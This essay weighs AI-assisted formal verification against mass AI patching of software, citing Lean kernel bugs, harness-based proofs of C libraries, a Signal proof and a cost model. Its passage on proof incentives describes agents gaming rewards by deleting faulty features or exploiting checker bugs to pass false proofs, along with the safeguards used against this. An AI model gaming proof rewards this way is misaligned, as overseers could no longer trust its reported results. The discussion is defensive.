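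Lean's users can recheck proofs with nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof. It did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed. The disproof passed both checkers because the parameter, which Lean's kernel didn't check, contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors but less well against an attacker. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one bad proof in 10,000. But an attacker who knows a bug in each checker may be able to build a bad proof that passes both every time.

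Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had such errors too. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used a cybersecurity model to find more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the bugs were found through a deliberate search and nobody had run into them in ordinary work.

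Parts of Lean outside the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining these two results proves that an empty text is not empty. This works only in proofs that accept the output of compiled code as evidence, and Lean lists that among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader can spot it.

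In October, Lean began shipping a checker called con-leche that AI models had written and proved consistent under a researcher's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) expects any remaining errors to come mostly from Lean's compiler or runtime, so the team also made a Rust version, which uses a different compiler. The consistency proof still depends on the older kernel that checked it and on the assumption that standard set theory is consistent.

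So far these bugs have mattered little for verified software. The known exploits of the kernel need specially constructed input, which a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to contain. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The risk is greater if a customer accepts proofs from a supplier it doesn't trust, or if agents learn that a false proof is easier to produce than a true one.

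### Why defects per thousand lines mislead

An obvious way to compare verified and unverified software is to divide the number of bugs by the amount of code. The results make little sense:

| Software | Known bugs | Lines | Bugs per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three verified distributed systems | 16 | 108,000 | 0.15 |
| Linux kernel, one AI search | 948 | about 40 million | 0.02 |
| Android's Rust code, memory errors only | 1 | 5 million | 0.0002 |
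| seL4's verified C code | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The verified distributed systems have six times as many counted bugs per line as Linux, but the two counts aren't comparable. OpenAI's search of Linux counted only flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take control of it, and a single search won't have found them all. Fonseca and colleagues counted anything that made a server misbehave or weakened the guarantee, including faults in the tools. Their line counts also seem to include the proofs, which never run. All 16 bugs they found were in the specifications, tools and connecting code, which typically come to a few hundred lines. If those parts total 1,000 lines, they have 16 bugs per thousand lines.

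seL4's zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. At 0.3 bugs per thousand lines, one would expect three bugs in 10,000 lines, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The count alone therefore can't exclude a rate more than ten times the one in the table for Linux. The reason to trust those 10,000 lines is mainly the proof, and the clean record is modest support for it.

Verified programs would also have few bugs even without the proofs, because they are small and experts design them to be simple. seL4's developers kept device drivers out of the kernel and avoided several error-prone features of C, such as `goto` and unions. Attackers also have less reason to look for bugs in a research prototype than in a browser with billions of users, and nobody seems to have published an AI search for bugs in seL4 on the scale of the one in Linux.

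Comparing the verified and unverified parts of one project removes some of these differences. The same experts wrote both parts of seL4, and its developers say that the unverified configurations have fewer defects than normal software, but not zero. CompCert's bugs were in the unverified front end and the processor model. lean-zip's own crash was in its unverified archive reader. All three projects suggest that the verified parts have fewer defects, although the comparison is imperfect because the unverified parts are often the hardest to prove and may also be the hardest to get right.

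In all of these cases, the bugs in finished verified software were outside the proved property. This is partly true by definition, because no bug can violate a theorem if its proof is valid and its assumptions hold, and people can always attribute a bug to an assumption. The finding is still informative, because a faulty proof tool could have let ordinary coding errors through, and years of testing on CompCert and seL4 have not found a case of this.

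A verified system can still be unsafe to use. Verdi's servers crashed on real inputs even though the theorem proved about them remained true. But the proofs did narrow the search for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the connecting code, and these tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

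## What do proofs of existing software now cost, and what do they cover?

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert have held up well, but few other projects could have afforded them. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4's developers needed about two person-years to build the kernel and 20 to verify it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Each person therefore verified around 435 lines of C a year, or two per working day. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the verification cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C.

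Language models were already reducing this labour by spring 2026. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) has one of the few comparisons of similar tasks. Its author had once spent several months on a proof about a compiler, and a comparable proof of 7,800 lines took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. This is one expert's experience, and the older proof may have served as a model for the new one. The compiler was also part of a project built for verification, unlike ordinary C code.

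### From a fuzz test to a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported proofs about code of that ordinary kind. They didn't ask developers for specifications. Instead, they reused the harnesses that projects had already written for OSS-Fuzz. Lim and colleagues, a fuzzing group at the National University of Singapore, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and one of its harnesses into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it also builds in sanitizers, so that a memory error makes the program crash.
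2. A tool combines this program with a formal description of RISC-V processors and Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem states that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude comes across a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

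Suppose a harness for the heartbeat parser copies each input into a buffer of exactly the input's size before parsing it. In the unpatched program, a message with n = 65,535 triggers the sanitizer, so the theorem is false and has no valid proof. Claude would get stuck at the copy, because nothing in the code guarantees that all n bytes lie inside the message. That failed step shows where the check is missing. Once the check is added, the proof works by treating 19 + n > L and 19 + n ≤ L as separate cases.

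The theorem is about compiled code, and machine instructions fix the width of every number. A proof would therefore have to account for the 16-bit sum wrapping round to 18, which made the simpler argument fail. Compiler bugs can't invalidate the result, since the proof covers whatever instructions the compiler produced. People still have to trust the harness, the theorem's wording, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq.

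The proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000. The researchers can raise this limit by changing a setting, but they then have to repeat the proof. A program could satisfy the theorem and still contain a flaw that only larger inputs trigger, such as the libxml2 bug that needed an input of over two gigabytes.

### Hundreds of bugs, and a patch for each proof to stand on

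Anthropic's project to verify existing software with AI took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Since a line of C usually becomes several instructions, these proofs are much longer than seL4's for the same amount of code. Length matters less than it used to because nobody has to read the proofs.

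The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress. seL4's theorem states that the kernel does exactly what its specification describes, while most of the new theorems only rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Some prove more because their harnesses check more. For example, if a harness compresses data, decompresses it and stops with an error when the result differs from the original, a proof that the harness never fails also proves that compression loses no data. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard.

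Along the way, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, has since received a CVE number. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Under the theorem, every crash counts as a failure, whether or not an attacker could use it, so these bugs are not necessarily all vulnerabilities.

An agent rewarded for finishing proofs can cheat by deleting the faulty feature, as GenProg did, and then proving that the remaining code never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, logged every patch for audit, and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. For the heartbeat parser, such a proof might show that the patch changes the program's behaviour only when 19 + n is greater than L. The patch that drops every message would fail this test. The patch that omits the padding would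 still count as crash-free, but its condition would contain 3 + n instead of 19 + n, and a reviewer who knew the standard could spot the mistake without reading the code.

If a library needed a patch, the theorem applies to the patched version. Users of the current release don't have the guarantee until the maintainers, the same overworked volunteers who handle bug reports, accept and release the change. Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with published proofs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic was publishing a selection that included proofs for programs that had needed no changes, which may be why many of the other 91 libraries are missing. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude had been unable to prove. The 239 are therefore the successes, and dividing them by the number of libraries doesn't give a success rate.

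### A proof about one way of calling a library

A typical harness calls a few functions in a fixed order, and the proof covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library whose three functions open, read and close a stream of data. The read function should stop at the end of the data, but it compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the part that remains.

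The harness opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. This never reads past the end, because the whole stream remains before the first read. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the function checks the request against the full length of 64, not the 24 bytes remaining. It then copies bytes 41 to 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct for the harness, but it doesn't rule out this error, even though programs normally read streams in pieces.

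Lim and colleagues measured how much the real theorems leave out in 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of each library's public functions. They called 58% for zlib, 30.3% for the compression library zstd and 6.5% for cJSON, a JSON library with only about 4,000 lines of code. A proof about the cJSON harness could be true even if most of cJSON's public functions contained a buffer overflow. Lim and colleagues excluded OpenSSL, which is also among the 32, because it has more than 2,000 public functions and no one could properly review a harness that called them all.

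The 22.1% figure understates the coverage because it counts only the functions named in a harness, and one call to a parser can run a large part of a library's internal code. Two of the harnesses score 0%, though presumably they still run some library code. Harness writers also tend to choose the functions that handle untrusted data, which attackers can reach. Even so, when Lim and colleagues wrote broader harnesses and fuzzed the libraries with them, they found new bugs, though they don't say how many.

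In these broader harnesses, the input bytes determine which function to call next and with what arguments. The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a stream before opening it, because a crash after such a call would be the caller's fault. An AI workflow extracted the rules from code and documentation, and the researchers checked them by hand. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions.

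Proving that arbitrary sequences of calls never crash is much harder, and Lim and colleagues published these cases as a challenge to others. A prover can follow a fixed sequence step by step because it always starts from a fresh state. An arbitrary sequence has no fixed length, so the prover has to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every permitted call. For the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty function breaks it on the second read. In a real library, the invariant has to describe every buffer and table that persists between calls, and the agent has to prove that it holds for the machine code.

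### Security properties in Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to prove properties of the encryption in the messenger Signal. A proof that a messaging program never crashes would not cover these properties, because the program could still send every message unencrypted. Cryptographers have long written proofs about the design of such protocols, but a programmer can make a mistake when implementing a sound design. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, state that the new proof covers Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions".

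Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove and AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, which took four weeks. People had to review only about 1% of the code. Kohli and Chaudhuri mention over three million lines of proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, though the two figures may count different things. If the 1% refers to the proof code, people would have to review about 30,000 to 65,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, this would take one reviewer about four to eight weeks, so the human share of the work would still be substantial.

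DeepMind also tested whether the system could detect flaws. It put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove security, which may mean either that the program is faulty or that the prover is too weak. Two known bugs are too few to show how often the system would succeed.

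The theorem covers a test program for sessions and messages between two people. It doesn't cover all of Signal's library, let alone the app, which could still show a message to the wrong person or save it to disk unprotected.

### The same method on ordinary computers

Most computers and phones don't have RISC-V processors. On 30 October, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes this is the first published proof to follow an x86 program from start to exit when the program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Anthropic and Theorem had used musl, a simpler alternative.

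The string-comparison function shows how much harder this is. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions and four jumps. On Zellic's processor, glibc selects a hand-optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Before the program proper begins, glibc also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions. The proof assumes one specific processor model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

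| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 239 harnesses from 123 libraries | one test program built on Signal's library | one x86 program that uses glibc |
| What the theorem states | no crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | selected security guarantees | once the main program starts, it ends in a specified way |
| Lines of proof | about 180 million | over 3 million or about 6.5 million | no figure |
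| Time | a few weeks | four weeks | about six weeks, including the processor model |

A RISC-V proof doesn't cover the x86 version of the same library, because the compiler produces different instructions and some libraries include hand-written code for each type of processor. It is still good evidence about the x86 version, since most bugs are in the C source and would appear on any processor. Threads are a more serious omission. Anthropic's and Zellic's models both represent a program as doing one thing at a time, but servers and browsers do many things at once. Two threads that change the same data can corrupt it even if each is harmless alone.

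### Guarantees without a rewrite

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about C and C++ libraries already in use. This weakens the argument that guarantees require rewriting the software, at least for memory errors in parsers and similar code.

Safe Rust rules out memory errors whichever functions a program calls and in whatever order. These theorems about C libraries cover only the calls in their harnesses, but they also rule out ordinary crashes and endless loops, which Rust permits. The Cloudflare failure of 2025 was such a crash. A theorem of this kind about the program that failed would have been false, provided the harness could supply the oversized configuration file.

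Rewriting remains attractive when the old code is so tangled that nobody can state the invariants it relies on. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an AI prover that solves almost every task in several established benchmarks. However, it proved only 52.7% of a sample of statements about Rust code that a tool had translated into Lean. Loops, fixed-width arithmetic and data that changes in place caused much of the added difficulty, and all three are common in ordinary C code.

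### When the code changes

A theorem about a compiled program applies only to that exact program. Changing one line of source code can alter the instructions and move everything after them to new addresses, so the old proof no longer applies. Anthropic and Theorem's tool can generate the new theorem automatically, but proving it still costs money.

The cost of maintaining a proof depends on how much of it can be kept when the software changes. Suppose a library has six releases a year and its first proof cost C. If every release needs a completely new proof, upkeep costs 6C a year. If nine-tenths of the proof can be kept each time, upkeep costs about 0.6C a year. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared components as part of the remaining work. Hundreds of programs contain zlib, for example, and proving the same facts about it for each one would be wasteful.

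Agents can already do much of the proof repair. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a proof about a compression library. Whenever the researchers approved a change to the model or the specification, agents updated the rest of the proof to match. The work on the main decoding function still took 1,595 agent sessions. Proofs can also be rechecked automatically at some scale. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a project that runs thousands of proofs as part of its routine checks, though its engineers first had to make compilation faster.

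Updating a proof when the code changes can also catch bugs before release. If a change introduces a crash that the theorem rules out, nobody can repair the proof, and the failed attempt exposes the bug. For example, a proof that FFmpeg's video decoder cannot crash would probably have failed when someone tried to update it for the 2010 rewrite.

### Is choosing the theorem now the hard part?

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree, and point out that seL4's developers spent years on specification too. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

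AI models can also write specifications, and Tolmach and Klaus collect evidence on how well they do it. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in etcd, a database that many cloud systems rely on, it essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original paper on that algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, the leading models wrote specifications with nearly perfect syntax, but these matched the real program only about 46% of the time.

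In another study they cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both percentages are shares of all the statements, about a third of those Lean accepted differed in meaning from the original. Using a second model as a reviewer helps only partly. Such reviewers missed a quarter of the failures in specifications of Rust programs.

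Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by using specifications that already existed. The theorem "this test never fails" doesn't have to be translated from English, and developers have been maintaining the tests for years. Written standards can serve the same purpose, as RFC 1950 did for zlib. Such material is scarce outside parsers, compression and cryptography; no standard specifies, for example, who may open a company's invoices.

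Proving is still difficult. The 52.7% success rate on translated Rust code dates from October 2026, and Lim and colleagues' harnesses are ready-to-use specifications that still await proofs. Specifications can now express that a library never crashes under any legal sequence of calls, but proving this remains the obstacle. For access rules in a business program, writing the specification is probably harder than proving that the program meets it.

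### The price of a proof and the price of a patch

The clearest dollar figures come from benchmarks. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, first tried all 1,325 theorems, and the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 took over those it failed to prove. Together they proved every theorem for a recorded $643, or $0.48 each, though the true total is somewhat higher because about 16% of Luna's sessions had no recorded cost. Opus alone had cost $1,792. Simple proofs have become almost free at these prices, but a benchmark theorem is a tiny job compared with a proof of 600,000 lines.

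OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 in model fees for each flaw it validated and patched. The cost per triggered flaw was of the same order for the top three systems in DARPA's final. These figures exclude the time people spend reviewing the patches, whereas a finished proof needs almost no review beyond its theorem and assumptions.

If proving one entry point cost $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a search like OpenAI's would find and patch about eight flaws for the same money. The proof effort also finds bugs. If the "hundreds" Claude found were 300, that is about 1.3 per entry point, so each bug would have cost roughly $8,000, including the proof. Whether that is a good price depends on the library. A fuzzer and a few agents might have found most of those bugs for less, but they couldn't have shown that no others remained within the theorem's limits.

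A real comparison would require the full cost of proving a library, including failed attempts and engineers' time, as well as the number of exploitable bugs and the cost of updating the proof after an ordinary release. Nobody seems to have published all of these for the same library. Lim and colleagues say the cost of generating proofs, among other things, must still fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

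## Does cheap patching replace proofs or only buy time?

A team that expects proofs to take less work in the future can patch now and prove later, or it can decide that patching is enough. People who work on software security disagree about which is better, partly because they disagree about how quickly patching and proofs will each improve.

### Good enough for most software

Mozilla is the most prominent advocate of patching. In April 2026, Mozilla's Bobby Holley wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In Holley's view, the industry had until then fought attackers to a draw. Companies like Mozilla thought it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a nearly unlimited budget.

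Holley, whom Nick R.J. quotes, argues that attackers have the advantage when people can find flaws that machines can't, because they can put months of expert work into a single flaw. Suppose a browser has 200 such flaws and an expert needs six months to find each. An attacker needs to find only one, while Mozilla would need 100 person-years to find them all. If a model can find each flaw for $1,000, Mozilla can find them all for $200,000, which is still 200 times what the attacker pays for one but is an amount Mozilla can afford.

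Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, compares the new tools to a better swimming pool filter because they remove more bugs without adding any, so each fix leaves fewer in the code. Schneier agreed with Mozilla, assuming that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Others doubt that bugs do enough harm to justify proofs. Even the newsletter *march april 2025 progress in guaranteed safe ai* (2025), whose author works full time on AI-written proofs, quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the problem his research was meant to solve. It also notes that curl had only 23 CVEs in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Those low numbers turned out to reflect how little people had searched, since by December 2026 curl had 19 CVEs waiting for a single release. Few of curl's recent flaws are serious, though, so Hoare may still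 be right about the harm.

Schneier's assumption about quick patches is the weak point, because maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also identifies validating, patching and shipping as the bottleneck. The benefits may also be uneven. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that language models do best on code like their training data, which is mostly widely used open source. A search that works well on Firefox may work less well on a water plant's private software.

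### Attackers need only one bug

Galois looked at the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in one month and drew the opposite conclusion. Attackers can use the same models and need only one good bug, so defenders have to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one. If the developers fix 99% of them, ten remain, and the attacker still has a 40% chance of finding at least one. That is much better than near certainty, but probably still too risky for most hospitals.

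Galois would instead prove that critical components, such as memory isolation and access control, behave as intended. It calls such a proof "the last patch you need". Anthropic also wrote in October that the standard defences were no longer sufficient. Trying to prove something can also expose flaws. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting.

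A proof removes the need for further patches only for the flaws it rules out. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, although every audited component on the blockchain worked as specified. According to Runtime Verification, the compromise happened in the operational systems around those components. Galois' own example is an attempted intrusion, using Claude and GPT models, into water infrastructure that serves more than five million people around Monterrey, Mexico, but Galois doesn't identify a software flaw that a proof would have excluded.

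Proofs also become much harder as programs grow. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites limited data, mostly from seL4, suggesting that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. At that rate, even if experts could verify seL4's 10,000 lines in eight person-years, Linux's 40 million lines would take 128 million person-years. The essay predicted that AI would speed up the work by a factor of three to ten over the following few years, and recommended keeping verification projects well below 500,000 lines.

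AI has since done better than that, at least for limited theorems, which it proved about 123 libraries in a few weeks. Most of those theorems only rule out crashes when a harness calls the library in a particular way, so proofs of full specifications may still follow the square law. If so, dividing programs into isolated parts would save effort. Based on seL4's actual effort of 20 person-years per 10,000 lines, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years to verify as one piece but only 200 as ten independent pieces. This supports Galois' plan to start with critical components.

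### Patch now and prepare the proofs

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* comes closest to a middle position, recommending proofs for small, widely used programs alongside measures that work sooner and on larger ones. Patching is one such measure, and it can also prepare a project for later proofs. The newsletter's author suggests proving that the patches are correct. Many maintainers distrust AI-written code, but if a patch came with a proof, they could help write the specification and wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote the patch. The project would then have part of a specification as well as a fix.

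The preparation can be useful before anyone finishes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that developers can use a formal model of a program as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests, which check that later changes haven't broken anything. They cite Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs.

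But extra time helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. The people who know what a program should do are usually its maintainers, who are busy with vulnerability reports. In *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Niplav thought that a mass patching effort might have less than a year before attackers could use open-weight models of similar strength. Niplav also warned that some flaws, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, are partly or wholly in the hardware. Software fixes for these, where they exist, slow the computer down.

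### Does patching keep bad code alive?

If patching makes bad code tolerable, the code's owners have less reason to replace it. Few people seem to have argued this about AI patching specifically, but Hansen (2026) raises a related worry in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, that software engineering was sloppy before language models and companies are now speeding up the same bad practices. Hansen would verify existing code where possible "and rewrite the rest", and doubts that better models will be enough if ordinary engineers don't know that provably correct code is an option.

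So far, patching and replacement have gone together at some large companies. Google moved new Android code to safer languages while it kept fuzzing the old code, and Mozilla's prototype freeze closed off a whole route of attack in Firefox. Large numbers of bug reports can also show managers how much bad code costs. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) expects commercial pressure to favour assurance, because once AI makes writing programs very fast, the remaining gains come from making sure they are correct. Google and Mozilla can afford to both patch and replace, but a small firm that gets free patches for an old C program may well keep it for another ten years.

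### When does a proof start to pay?

According to Keles, Kleppmann's prediction that verification would become cheap and mainstream had come true by November 2026. But if costs are still falling, a project may save money by waiting to verify its software.

Suppose flaws that a proof would rule out cost a program's owner an average of D dollars a year. The proof costs C dollars today, and its price falls at a continuous rate g, so after t years it costs C × e^(−gt). The owner's discount rate, roughly the interest rate, is r.

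If the owner waits one more year, the flaws cost about D. In return, the owner saves g times the current price because the proof gets cheaper, plus r times the price in interest. Waiting pays until these are equal:

*D = (r + g) × the current price of the proof*

Solving for the date gives ln((r + g)C/D)/g years from now. If the result is negative, the proof already pays.

In an illustrative case, C = $10 million, D = $1 million, r = 5%, and the price of a proof halves every year, so g = 0.693. The total cost is lowest if the proof is done after about 2.9 years, when its price has dropped to $1.35 million. Waiting until then costs about $3.9 million in present value, including losses and the proof, compared with $10 million for proving today and $20 million for patching forever.

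In this model, a single improvement in patching only delays the proof, however large the improvement is. If better patching halves D, the date moves from 2.9 to 3.9 years. Each halving of D adds exactly one year because the proof's price halves every year. Removing 90% of the losses would postpone the proof by only 3.3 years.

Patching can replace the proof only if it keeps improving. If it halved the losses every year, D would fall as fast as the proof's price, and the proof would never become worthwhile. Holley's prediction that defenders will win is, in effect, a prediction that patching will keep improving in this way. Firefox's record in 2026 doesn't yet support it, since the supply of flaws had not run out after seven months.

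Proofs could also stop getting cheaper. If the price levelled off at $100,000, a proof would cost $5,000 a year in interest at 5%. Patching would then be enough for any program that loses less than $5,000 a year to flaws that a proof would prevent, and there may be a great many such programs.

### Attackers, disasters and upkeep

The assumptions behind the 2.9 years are too simple for most real programs. The table changes one at a time:

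| Change to the example | Years until the proof pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 |
| AI attackers double the losses every year | 1.4 |
| A 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 billion failure | 0.3 |
| Yearly upkeep costs 60% of a new proof | 3.7 |
| Yearly upkeep costs as much as six new proofs | 6.1 |
| Tests and specifications from patching halve the proof's cost | 1.9 |
| The person who pays bears only 1% of the losses | 9.5 |

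If AI attackers do double the losses every year, which nobody has measured, patching has to improve just as fast to keep them level.

A rare disaster can matter more than all the ordinary losses. A 0.5% yearly chance of losing $1 billion adds $5 million a year to D, so the proof pays for itself within about four months. Averages also understate the danger to a company that couldn't survive the loss. But the owner should count only disasters that the proof would prevent. A proof about KelpDAO's blockchain components would not have prevented the $292 million loss.

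An old objection to proofs is that they have to be maintained as the software changes. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original. seL4's developers needed about a person-year to update the proofs after adding one feature to the kernel. At Amazon Web Services, small and apparently unrelated edits have broken proofs, and engineers on a verified authorization system reported that this eventually delayed releases. Donaldson thinks the critique would be much weaker if AI can repair proofs largely automatically, and he sees growing evidence that it can.

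In the table, the cost of maintaining a proof falls along with the cost of writing a new one. If maintenance instead cost a fixed amount above D every year, the proof would never pay for itself.

Patching can also make the proof happen sooner, because each fix can leave behind a test, an assertion or a better harness to build on. Anthropic and Theorem, for example, built their theorems from existing harnesses. If these additions halve the cost of the proof, they cancel the one-year delay caused by halving the losses. A patch without a test or an explanation still causes the delay but doesn't lower the cost of the proof.

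### Who pays for the proof, and who bears the loss?

Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality because users, not developers, bear most of the cost. In the example, a developer who bears 1% of the losses would wait 9.5 years before proving the software correct. By then, the losses and the proof together would have cost society about $7.6 million in present value, nearly twice as much as proving at the right time. A volunteer who bears none of the losses has no financial reason to prove the software correct.

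Companies that use the software have a free-rider problem because each would prefer that another company paid for the proof first. If 20 of them each lose $50,000 a year, a proof would be worthwhile for the group after 2.9 years, but any one company would wait 7.2 years before paying for it alone. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Niplav estimated that fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software would cost $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean was about $140 billion because a few very expensive scenarios raised it. Niplav thought the estimate was too low because it left out human reviewers and testing infrastructure. OpenAI's search of Linux has since cost $1.2 million in model fees, so $1.9 billion would pay for nearly 1,600 searches of that size. Model fees may therefore no longer be the main difficulty.

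Even $1.9 billion could be a good investment. The newsletter's author compared it with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to security software cost large companies an estimated $5 billion. But the author doubted that mass patching would be cost-effective, because popular open-source software already seemed fairly secure. That judgement dates from 2025, before the searches that found thousands of flaws in such software.

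In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage proposes that the US government correct the market failure with a national programme. It would use AI to fix open-source code before attackers find the flaws, and would pay for tools for defenders of critical infrastructure. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, says cyber incidents in US health care cost more than $15 billion in 2023. That total presumably includes incidents caused by stolen passwords and other problems that neither a patch nor a proof would address.

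Some evidence suggests that funding improves open-source security. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) found a moderate correlation between funding and better security practices, and some sign that projects with more separate funders also did better. The study measured practices rather than flaws, and well-run projects may attract more money. Alpha-Omega argues that payment also changes who is responsible, citing curl's paying customers, who kept their support during curl's July break. A funder who wants a lasting guarantee could write similar contracts for proofs and their upkeep.

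### Which code should come first?

A proof is worth most when it prevents large losses, costs little and rarely needs updating. The table applies the model to three kinds of code, plus one part of a web application. The figures are again invented, and the price of a proof still halves every year.

| Code | Preventable loss per year | Proof cost today | Yearly upkeep, in new proofs | When the proof pays |
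|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable file parser | $1 million | $2 million | 0.1 | in about nine months |
| Fast-changing web application | $500,000 | $20 million | 6 | in about eight years |
| The application's permission check only | $300,000 | $1 million | 0.6 | in about two years |
| Cryptographic protocol | $5 million | $5 million | 0.2 | now |

The order is more reliable than the dates. Halving the loss for the parser would make its date a year later, but still long before the date for the whole web application.

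**A stable file parser** reads untrusted data, often has a written standard, and may change little from year to year. The essay on cyber resilience suggests starting with small libraries that many programs share, such as zlib, which has about 55,000 lines of code. By the square law, verifying zlib to seL4's standard would take around 600 person-years without AI. Anthropic's theorems for such libraries rule out less than that standard does, but they cover the crashes and memory errors that attackers most often look for in a parser. If a safe-language version is available, it may prevent most of the losses that verification would, and only the rest should count towards D.

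A fast-changing web application is a poor candidate for proof as a whole. Keles compares the database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and the user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. Many of the application's flaws will be logic bugs. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* describes Anthropic's test of four ways of using language models to find such bugs. The simplest worked best, which offers some encouragement for patching. The developers could patch most of the application and move the rules about who may see what into one small component. That component would change less often than the pages around it, so proving it correct and keeping the proof up to date would take less work.

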